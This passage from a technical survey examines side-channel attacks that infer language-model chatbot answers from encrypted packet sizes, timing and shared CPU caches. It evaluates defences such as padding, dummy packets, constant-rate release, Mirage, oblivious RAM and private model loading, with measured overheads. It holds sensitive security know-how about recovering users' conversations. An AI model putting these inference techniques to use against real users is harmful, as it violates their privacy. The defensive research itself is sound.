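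Microsoft also advises concerned users to choose services that do not stream. The whole answer then arrives as a single group, which hides all the intermediate positions, though an observer can still measure the total response time.

### Applications that unpack a protected stream

Many companies build chatbots on a large provider's API, and their servers can undo the provider's protection. The provider may send the chatbot's server two tokens in one padded packet, but the server then forwards each token to the user in a separate packet without padding. An observer near the user sees only the packets from the chatbot's server.

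*NetEcho* examined seven common arrangements and found full protection in only one, the chat websites run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which grouped tokens and padded the packets to several thousand bytes. The same companies' APIs relied on small groups of tokens, and DeepSeek's chat website had no protection. Developers of other chatbots rarely add their own protection. Common software for building chatbots does not support padding, and adding a non-standard field to the messages can break programs that expect the usual format.

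The researchers compared GPT-4o's API with a chatbot that forwarded answers from it. They asked questions about medical diagnoses and legal clauses, with ten topics in each field. They used group sizes and token lengths to classify the conversations. They also tried to reconstruct the text with a program that searched its own earlier conversations for similar traffic and had a language model write an answer that fitted the observed lengths.

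| Result | GPT-4o's API | Chatbot that forwards it |
|---|---|---|
| Topic identified, medical | 73% | 92% |
| Topic identified, legal | 81% | 89% |
| Character similarity of reconstructed answers, medical | 47% | 85% |
| Character similarity of reconstructed answers, legal | 49% | 86% |

Forwarding sends each token in its own packet, which makes exact positions visible again. It does not restore the original delays, because tokens that reach the chatbot's server together leave it at almost the same time. Consistent with this, group sizes alone identified the topic in only about 11% of cases on the chatbot, as on the API, so the improvement must come from the lengths of the individual tokens.

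*NetEcho* reports an average success rate of 95% in recovering conversations across all the arrangements, but it counts a similarity of at least 50% as a success. That threshold comes from earlier work, which applied it to similarity of meaning. By that measure, the examples the program retrieved before reconstructing anything already averaged 86% similarity for medical answers and 84% for legal ones, so the character scores in the table are better evidence.

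They also estimated that padding all the way to the user would reduce topic recognition to the level possible from group sizes alone. For GPT-4o, whose groups nearly always hold two tokens, that level is chance. For DeepSeek's API, accuracy would fall from 94% to about 73% on medical conversations and from 89% to about 54% on legal ones. DeepSeek uses multi-token prediction, so its group sizes depend on the text. A service that works this way has to hide both the number of tokens in each group and their lengths.

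### Random delay

Suppose a token is ready every 20 ms and the service delays each packet by a random time between 0 and 20 ms. The packets stay in order, so the observer can still number them. The random delay has a standard deviation of 20/√12, about 5.8 ms. Like network jitter, it affects the packets at both ends of a gap, so the error in each gap is √2 times as large, about 8.2 ms, which is enough to hide small differences between single decode steps.

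It does not hide the average speed, because this error does not build up either. Over 100 gaps the total error is still 8.2 ms, or 0.08 ms per token. The observer can also average over several requests. If *σ* is the standard deviation of the random delay and *k* answers have the same text, the noise in the average time of a given token is

*σ* / √*k*

For 100 answers, this is about 0.6 ms. A pause that occurs at the same token in every answer would therefore become visible again.

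Averaging works here because the added delay has the same distribution whether the model was fast or slow, so the average times still differ. A delay that made the timing of fast responses match that of slow ones would prevent this, but the match would have to be very close.

Yan and Zhang measured how well such an imitation works for the time to first token. A server can often answer sooner when a new prompt begins like an earlier one, because it can reuse stored work. A customer could time such requests to find out what another customer had sent. With 10 measurements per prompt, a classifier distinguished reused from new work with a score of 0.81, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With 20 measurements, the score was 0.96.

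They then added random delays to the fast responses to match recent slow ones. The classifier still scored 0.67 with 20 measurements. The slow responses in the test took longer than typical recent ones, so some of the random delays were too short. Holding every response until a high threshold had passed lowered the score to 0.53 but raised the average added delay from 10 to 35 ms.

### Dummy packets

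No comparable test of random delays between output tokens seems to exist. In the closest experiment, McDonald and Bar Or simulated sending dummy packets at random intervals, about two for every real one. They prefer this to a fixed rhythm because it doesn't delay the real tokens, though it produces two to three times as much traffic.

Dummy packets lowered the average score of a timing-only classifier from 75% to 72% across the eight models tested, with almost no change for two of them. The dummy packets disturbed sizes more, and the average score of a size-only classifier fell from 89% to 82%.

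Dummy packets also interfere with counting, which these scores do not measure. With two dummies per token, packet 150 would carry roughly token 50. If real and dummy packets followed each other at random, the typical error would be

√(150 × 1/3 × 2/3) ≈ 6 tokens

An observer who knew the share of dummies could thus still estimate positions, but no longer read them off exactly.

*NetEcho* tested smaller numbers of dummies by inserting copies of existing packets at random places. With one copy for every five real packets, the accuracy of topic recognition stayed above 77% in five of six settings and fell to 30% in the sixth. With one copy for every real packet, accuracy fell to between 12% and 39%. The results fluctuated too much to show precisely how many dummies a service would need. In the sixth setting, for example, accuracy was 69% with 1% dummies and 94% with 5%.

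### Constant-rate release

With constant-rate release, the server sends one message at every tick of a fixed clock. If no token is ready, it sends an empty message of the same size. If several are ready, it sends one and keeps the rest for later ticks. The delays between messages are the same apart from network jitter, so an observer can learn nothing from them about single decode steps.

In 2024, Carlini and Nasr used the delays in GPT-4o's answers in several languages to calculate how much bandwidth and delay this defence would add. A tick of 10 ms caused almost no delay but increased bandwidth by 50% to 300%. A tick of 80 ms increased bandwidth by less than 10% and delayed the text by 4 to 13 ms per token. They considered the method practical because the delays varied within a fairly narrow range. They expect it to stop their attacks completely, but they don't report trying the attacks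 on protected traffic.

The general rule follows from comparing the tick *τ* with the time per output token *d*. If the tick is shorter, the server sends *d*/*τ* messages for each token, so the number of extra messages per token is

*d*/*τ* − 1

If the model produces a token every 20 ms and the server sends a message at every 10 ms tick, every second message is empty and the traffic doubles. Each token waits at most 10 ms for the next tick.

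If the tick is longer than the time per token and each message carries only one token, a queue builds up. Token *n* then waits about

(*n* − 1) × (*τ* − *d*)

If a model generates one token every 20 ms and the system releases one every 25 ms, token 101 is delayed by half a second. Releasing one every 80 ms increases that delay to six seconds.

This rule does not fully explain Carlini and Nasr's figures. An increase of 50% to 300% at 10 ms would mean that tokens took 15 to 40 ms on average. At 80 ms, sending one token per message would then add at least 40 ms per token, far more than the reported 4 to 13 ms. The figures would be easier to reconcile if a message could carry several tokens, or if the calculation counted empty messages as smaller than real ones. Smaller empty messages would save bandwidth, but an observer could recognise them by their size.

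Letting each message carry several tokens avoids the queue. If the service sends a message every 80 ms and generates a token every 20 ms, each message needs room for at least four tokens, and somewhat more to absorb bursts from speculative decoding. The service has to pad every message to the size of a full one. This is the same as grouping tokens by a timer and padding the messages, and a token waits on average about half the interval between messages.

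Choosing the tick is difficult because a service's speed changes, by more than a factor of two in Zhang and colleagues' measurements of GPT-4o. With a 20 ms tick that suits a quiet server, half the messages would be empty when each token takes 40 ms, and tokens would queue if the time per token fell to 15 ms. The server could adjust the tick to its current speed, but the tick would then reveal that speed.

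Regular timing does not necessarily hide token positions. If a queue keeps every message full and each carries one token, message 50 carries token 50, so an observer can number the tokens exactly. Enough empty messages prevent exact counting. If at least 90% of the messages carry one token each, as with Carlini and Nasr's 80 ms interval, message 100 carries a token roughly between 90 and 100. If messages are sent every 10 ms and each token takes 20 ms to generate, message 200 carries about token 100, and the uncertainty depends on how well the observer knows the model's speed.

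### The end of the stream

An observer can still estimate the number of tokens from how long a perfectly regular stream lasts, or from how long an answer sent all at once takes to arrive. To hide the length, the server has to keep sending empty messages after the last token, or hold back a complete answer until a fixed time has passed.

The number of tokens in a translation can reveal the target language, so Zhang and colleagues proposed padding every answer to the longest expected length. They calculated that this would increase the average response time of the model Tower by 93%, because Korean needs about twice as many tokens as the other languages. For MBart50 and M2M100, whose vocabularies produce more similar token counts across languages, the increase would be about 13%.

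The number of bytes has to be equal too, since an observer can see the size of the encrypted answer. For Tower, matching the longest language, Russian, would take 67% more bytes on average. For the other two models, matching Hindi would take 108% more. Protecting a model can therefore take much more bandwidth even when it adds little time.

They also tried a method with less overhead, asking the model for answers of a fixed length. In three classification tasks, they replaced "Provide an explanation" with a request for a 60-word explanation. An observer who knew the exact number of tokens had inferred GPT-4o's classification in 88.2% of cases, and the new instruction lowered this to 61.9%. For Gemma 2, the success rate rose from 79.3% to 80.3%. Instructing the model therefore cannot replace padding by the server.

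Translations of similar sentences have similar lengths, so they need little padding. A general chatbot's answers may have ten tokens or several thousand, and padding them all to the maximum would be very wasteful. A service could round lengths up instead. If no answer exceeds 1,000 tokens and the service rounds up to the next hundred, the observer can distinguish only ten lengths. If all lengths are equally likely, the average answer needs about 50 tokens of padding, which takes one second at 20 ms per token. When an answer is streamed, the user has the full text before the padding begins. A service that delivers each answer all at once would have to delay it by that second on average.

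### Why holding back only the first token fails

Constant-rate release could also hide the time to first token if the server began sending empty messages as soon as it received the prompt. Delaying the answer is a simpler way to hide a fast start, but the delay has to apply to every token. Yan and Zhang explain why in their work on Mirage, a 2026 defence. They designed it for the stored prompts described above, so they consider an observer who is a customer timing answers to their own requests. The same reasoning applies to anyone who can see the stream.

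The model keeps producing tokens while the server holds back the first one. If the hold lasts 300 ms and each token takes 20 ms, 15 more tokens queue up behind it. The table compares this with delaying the whole stream by 300 ms, for a model whose first token is ready after 400 ms.

| Token | Ready (ms) | Sent if only the first token is held (ms) | Sent if the whole stream is shifted (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
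| 1 | 400 | 700 | 700 |
| 2 | 420 | 700 | 720 |
| 3 | 440 | 700 | 740 |
| 16 | 700 | 700 | 1,000 |
| 17 | 720 | 720 | 1,020 |

If the server holds only the first token, 16 tokens leave together at 700 ms. The observer can multiply the 15 extra tokens by 20 ms to find the length of the hold. The observer can also work it out from the later tokens, which keep their original times. Token 17 arrives at 720 ms, and counting back 16 steps of 20 ms gives 400 ms, the true time of the first token.

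Mirage avoids the burst by delaying every token equally. It chooses a target time *M* for the first token, based on how long recent prompts took when the server could not reuse stored work. If the first token is ready at time *F*, the added delay is

Δ = max(0, *M* − *F*)

A token that is ready at time *a*ᵢ leaves at *e*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ + Δ. Because Δ is the same for all tokens, it cancels out of the gaps:

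*e*ᵢ − *e*ᵢ₋₁ = *a*ᵢ − *a*ᵢ₋₁

In the example, all the gaps remain 20 ms, so an observer who counts back from token 17 gets 700 ms, the false start time that the server is meant to show.

When Mirage delays a request, the entire answer comes later, including its last token. In a test with Llama 3 8B, Mirage raised the median time to first token from about 150 ms to 418 ms for a request that could reuse stored work. It imposes this delay only when someone tries several different continuations of the same sensitive prompt in quick succession, as an attacker guessing its content would. An ordinary first request still took 150 ms, compared with 417 ms when all sensitive requests were delayed. The graphics processor can work on other requests during the delay because the server holds the finished tokens just before sending them.

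Distinguishing attackers from ordinary users requires knowing who sent each request. When Yan and Zhang counted all users together, many people asking different questions about one shared document looked like an attack, and Mirage delayed 93% of their requests. The median time to first token was then 87 ms instead of 25 ms. In a simulation that counted each user separately, Mirage delayed none of these requests.

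Yan and Zhang tested the protection by giving classifiers the times of 16 output tokens. Without a defence, classifiers using all the times distinguished reused from new work with a score of 0.99 on Llama 3 8B, and those using only the gaps after the first token scored 0.90. With Mirage, the scores fell to 0.56 and 0.53. The second drop is surprising because Mirage leaves the gaps unchanged, so it should not remove information from them. Yan and Zhang attribute this drop to setting the target time according to the server's current load. They did not test a server that held back only the first token, so their argument against that method relies on the burst it must cause.

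Mirage hides whether the server had already processed some of the prompt. It doesn't change the intervals between the answer's tokens, so an observer who could number the tokens without Mirage can number them just as well with it. Yan and Zhang explicitly exclude the number of tokens from what they try to protect.

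## Constant-time decoding and isolation on a shared machine

Grouping tokens and releasing them at regular intervals protects the packets that leave a server. But a program on the same machine can detect the decode steps before any packet exists. Defences against such a program have to change the computation or keep other programs away from the memory and hardware that the computation uses.

"Constant-time decoding" can refer to two changes. In one sense, every decode step takes the same amount of time, which removes timing differences that depend on the text. In the stricter sense, familiar from cryptographic software, the program's memory accesses also don't depend on the token, so an observer can't infer its value from them. With either change, an observer can still detect each step and so number the tokens.

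### Steps of equal length

Ordinary decoding steps already take nearly equal time. Umar, Marathe and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Memory Side-Channel Protection for Embedding Generation in Machine Learning*, point out that the standard layers of a language model perform the same operations whatever the input. Step durations still vary with the length of the text and the load on the server. To make them equal, the software would have to extend every step to the duration of the slowest one expected. In the earlier figures for OpenAI's Codex, the typical step grew from 13.5 to 18.2 ms with longer inputs, so padding to the longer duration would lengthen the steps of short conversations by 35%. The vLLM server took 28 ms per token with 8 requests and 56 ms per token with 56 requests, so padding would double its decoding time whenever it was quiet.

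Padding also makes the observer's clock steadier. The error of a single clock grows as *s* × √*n*, where *s* is the variation per step and *n* is the number of steps. The table shows the effect, assuming normally distributed errors, after 165 steps, which is about the average answer length in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

| Variation per step (*s*) | Typical error after 165 steps | Chance of a wrong number |
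|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 1.03 periods | 63% |
| 0.02 | 0.26 periods | 5% |
| 0.01 | 0.13 periods | 0.01% |

When every decoding step takes the same time, a gap twice the usual length always means a missed token, whereas normally it could also mean a slow step. Estimates from the total response time also improve, because the time per token no longer changes with the load.

The timing of speculative decoding is harder to even out. Its steps take about equally long, but the number of tokens each step produces depends on the text. A service can avoid this leak by turning speculative decoding off. In Sah's measurements, that would cut the speed on plain text from 193 to about 96 tokens a second. A busy server would lose less speed, because it gains less from speculative decoding.

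The software could instead keep speculative decoding and release the same number of tokens after every step. In the earlier four-draft example, a step takes 12 ms and produces 3.4 tokens on average. Every step produces at least one token, but releasing only one would take 12 ms per token, slower than the 10 ms of ordinary decoding. Releasing three would take 4 ms per token. However, 36% of steps produce fewer than three, so the software would need a reserve of finished tokens, and the text would start later. An observer of the output could then track the position by counting three tokens per step, whereas uneven steps leave it uncertain.

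### Reading the whole embedding table

The simplest way to hide which row of the embedding table the model uses is to read every row for every token and keep only the right one. Umar and colleagues did this with processor instructions that copy or discard a row without branching, since a branch could reveal when the right row was read.

For a Llama model with eight billion parameters and two-byte numbers, the table has a size of

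128,256 × 4,096 × 2 bytes ≈ 1.05 GB

Reading it at 50 GB per second takes 21 ms. If a graphics card does the rest of the step in 10 ms, the scan lengthens the step to 31 ms and cuts the model's speed to about a third. The scan matters less if the whole model runs on the main processor, which has to read nearly all of the model's roughly 16 GB at every step anyway. That takes 320 ms at the same speed, so the scan adds less than 7%.

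Umar and colleagues timed the scan on GPT-2 medium, an older model with 355 million parameters and a 196 MB table. The scan added 20 ms per token, so the program read the table at only about 10 GB per second. The added time hardly changed when the model served 8 or 12 requests at once, which suggests that each scan ran on a single processor core. At that speed, scanning the Llama table would take about 100 ms. The estimate of 21 ms therefore assumes that the software divides each scan among several cores.

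A full scan, in which the model reads every row at each step, would probably make positions easier to detect. An observer normally has to check the whole vocabulary, because any row could be next. With a full scan, the observer needs to watch only a few rows, so each check is much faster and every step offers several chances of detection.

### Cheaper protection for the embedding lookup

Oblivious RAM stores data so that the pattern of memory accesses does not reveal which entry a program is looking up. Circuit ORAM, the version that worked best for Umar and colleagues, keeps the entries in a tree and assigns each to a random path from the root to a leaf. To fetch an entry, the program reads its whole path and then assigns the entry to a new random path, so two lookups of the same token look unrelated. This is usually much faster than a full scan because a path contains only a small part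 of the tree.

Umar and colleagues also tested deep hash embedding, which replaces the lookup with a calculation. In their version, 2,048 simple formulas turn the token's number into a list of values, which a small neural network converts into the numerical features the model needs. The program performs the same operations and reads the same memory for every token.

Each method was tested by running GPT-2 medium on a server processor with 256-token prompts. The times to first token are for a single request.

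| Method | Time per output token, 1 request | Time per output token, 12 requests | Time to first token | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lookup | 37.2 ms | 117.6 ms | 184 ms | – |
| Full scan | 57.1 ms | 139.6 ms | 535 ms | None |
| Circuit ORAM | 38.6 ms | 126.9 ms | 251 ms | 38% |
| Computed embedding | 38.9 ms | 118.9 ms | 190 ms | 4% |

With one request, the full scan lengthened the time per output token by 53%, and the other two methods lengthened it by 4–5%. Computed embeddings did better than Circuit ORAM on prompts and with many requests, but they changed the model. Umar and colleagues had to briefly retrain the whole model, and its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose from 14.6 to 15.0. They describe their study as the first to evaluate this method for language models. Because the model was small and old, it is unclear how much quality a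 current one would lose.

Circuit ORAM could also expose the length of the prompt. It must handle lookups one at a time, and the figures above imply that each prompt token adds about (251 − 184) / 256 ≈ 0.26 ms. An observer who could tell these lookups apart could count the prompt's tokens, but not identify them. Unprotected lookups are too quick to count. Umar and colleagues explicitly do not try to hide token counts.

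Moving the lookup to a graphics card avoids these drawbacks if the card has about 1 GB free for the Llama table. This was the only arrangement that defeated Gao and colleagues' method, but they note that researchers have also found ways to measure a graphics card's caches. The method they cite reveals only which cache set a program used, which would make many tokens look alike.

### Protecting the conversion to text

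None of these methods protects the detokenizer. Umar and colleagues leave it to the user's device, which they assume is safe. *OTRO* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) protects it on the server, in a confidential virtual machine connected to a graphics processor.

They put the detokenizer's table into Circuit ORAM and padded every entry to the length of the longest token, so that a lookup would not reveal the length of the text. This took 50 to 68 MB of extra memory and changed the time per output token by less than 1%. The time overhead is small because a protected lookup takes microseconds and each output token needs only one. Decoding is slow enough for an observer to time the tokens, and this also leaves plenty of time for the protected lookup.

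The tokenizer is much harder to protect because it makes 15 to 20 lookups per prompt token in quick succession. Circuit ORAM made it 19 times slower and roughly tripled the average time to first token. Running the tokenizer on the graphics processor took 632 times as long as normal. Lee and colleagues therefore kept dozens of differently shuffled copies of the tables, so the software could reshuffle used copies while it read from a fresh one. They also let the graphics processor start on the beginning of a prompt while the tokenizer worked on the rest.

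This design needed 1.2 to 2.4 GB of extra memory. For three of the four models, it roughly doubled the time to first token on prompts of 2,000 words but added no delay at 100,000 words. The fourth, Gemma 3 with four billion parameters, processed prompts too quickly for the reshuffling to keep up.

Even when an observer can't tell lookups apart, the number of lookups can reveal information about the prompt. Lee and colleagues calculated how well an observer could identify a prompt from a known set of 20,000. Knowing its length in bytes left as much uncertainty as a choice among about 47 equally likely prompts. Also knowing the exact number of lookups reduced this to about three. Adding dummy lookups until the total reached a multiple of 1,600 restored nearly all of the uncertainty and took at most 92 ms per prompt.

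Oblivious RAM protects the table but not the shared program code that reads it, so the detokenizer's calls still reveal the positions of output tokens. The software could make calls at fixed intervals, with dummy calls when no token is ready, as in constant-rate release. This should add little overhead at a few microseconds per lookup, but Lee and colleagues do not attempt to hide processing times. Fixed intervals might also not be enough if the model's layers run on the main processor from a shared file, because the model reads the same weights at every step and those accesses could reveal when each step occurs.

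### Accesses that depend on the text elsewhere in the model

Protecting the tables is not enough if the token determines which work the rest of the model skips. Jo and colleagues assumed that computing embeddings had already stopped the embedding table from leaking information, but PowerInfer's selective reading of weights still revealed the text.

Switching off this optimisation would stop the leak but lose a speed-up of up to twofold. Jo and colleagues also suggest placing the weights in a random order in an encrypted file. Encryption alone would not help, because it keeps the order of the data on the disk. The random order would stay the same between requests, so an observer who could send prompts to the model could learn it. Oblivious RAM would prevent that, but with more overhead.

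Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their component networks for each token, have a similar weakness. Weiss and colleagues cite an earlier attack that reconstructed responses from which components were active. Strictly constant-time decoding therefore has to cover the whole model, not just the tables at either end.

### Keeping other programs away from the model

Isolation stops the model from sharing memory or hardware with other programs, without changing the computation. The most direct defense against Gao and colleagues' method is to load the model into private memory instead of mapping its file into shared memory. In llama.cpp, this made loading 17% slower, and running two or more copies of the model for different users took nearly 32% more memory. Gao and colleagues consider the performance loss significant. It seems modest for a single user, because a model that normally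 loads in ten seconds would take less than two seconds longer, and the 17% figure does not measure decoding speed.

Private loading stops Flush+Reload on the embedding table, so it hides values and positions there. But some operating systems save memory by merging identical pages from different programs, which can make the table shared again. The detokenizer's library code also remains shared. A private copy would be a logical addition and should take little memory, but neither Gao and colleagues nor Weiss and colleagues tested one.

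Gao and colleagues prefer access control, which would let only approved programs share the memory that holds the model file while keeping the benefits of shared loading. Ordinary file permissions often cannot enforce this restriction on a personal computer, because most applications run under the same user account and can read the same files. The operating system would have to check which program is requesting access. Gao and colleagues noted in 2025 that programs for running local models lacked such a check.

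Cache partitioning reserves part of the shared last-level cache for the model's software. Intel offers this on its Xeon server processors but usually not on consumer ones, where most local models run. Gao and colleagues say partitioning would stop both Flush+Reload and Prime+Probe in that cache, but they report no test. The claim is plausible for Prime+Probe, which relies on programs competing for cache space, but less obvious for Flush+Reload, which relies on them sharing one copy of the data. Partitioning the last-level cache does not protect the first-level cache, where Weiss and colleagues measured token values.

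Their value measurement relies on simultaneous multithreading, which lets two programs run at once on one processor core and share its first-level cache. Turning multithreading off stops the measurement, and most consumer machines let users do this. Weiss and colleagues cite a performance loss of 25% to 35% from a 2019 article, which predates today's local language models. The loss could be smaller when a graphics card does most of the computation.

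On Intel's consumer processors since the 12th generation, only the faster cores have simultaneous multithreading, so running the detokenizer on a slower core should give the same protection as disabling it. Either way, the observer on another core can still detect detokenizer calls and count the tokens.

Weiss and colleagues also consider reshuffling the detokenizer's table while the program runs. The observer's knowledge of the cache patterns is then useless until they learn the new layout. In the tests, learning a layout took about six minutes with 250 specially designed prompts, or three hours with 7,650 ordinary ones, so reshuffling once a day would achieve little. Restarting the program has a similar effect but requires reloading the model. Neither measure affects the code signal that marks positions. Restarts also do not help against Gao and colleagues' method, because the embedding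 table's layout comes from the model file and does not change.

Both teams informed developers before publishing. Gao and colleagues reported the leak to all the relevant software developers and were working with them on remedies. Weiss and colleagues notified Hugging Face and the maintainers of llama.cpp. According to the Debian manual page of August 2026, private loading was still not llama.cpp's default.

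The following table compares the defences against an ordinary program on the same machine. A cloud provider that controls the operating system can get around most of the isolation measures, and none of them stops a probe that picks up electromagnetic emissions.

| Defence | Embedding lookups | Token values from the detokenizer | Token positions from the detokenizer | Consumer machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
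| Steps of equal length | Values and positions visible | Visible | Visible, with a steadier clock | Needs new software |
| Full scan or oblivious RAM for the embedding table | Values hidden, positions visible | Visible | Visible | Needs new software |
| Computed embeddings | Values hidden; other activity may reveal positions | Visible | Visible | Needs a retrained model |
| Embedding lookup on the graphics card | Hidden from the main processor's caches | Visible | Visible | Needs a suitable card |
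| Oblivious RAM for the detokenizer | Values and positions visible | Hidden | Visible | Tested on a server |
| Private loading of the model | Hidden unless the system merges identical pages | Visible | Visible | Available |
| Access control on the model file | Hidden unless the system merges identical pages | Visible | Visible | Missing from local model software in 2025 |
| Partitioning the last-level cache | Hidden, according to Gao and colleagues | Visible in the first-level cache | Uncertain | Rarely available |
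| No simultaneous multithreading | Values and positions visible | Hidden from first-level cache measurements | Visible | Usually available |
| Reshuffling the detokenizer's table | Values and positions visible | Hidden until the observer learns the new layout | Visible | Needs new software |
| Restarting the program | Values and positions visible | Hidden until the observer learns the new layout | Visible | Available |
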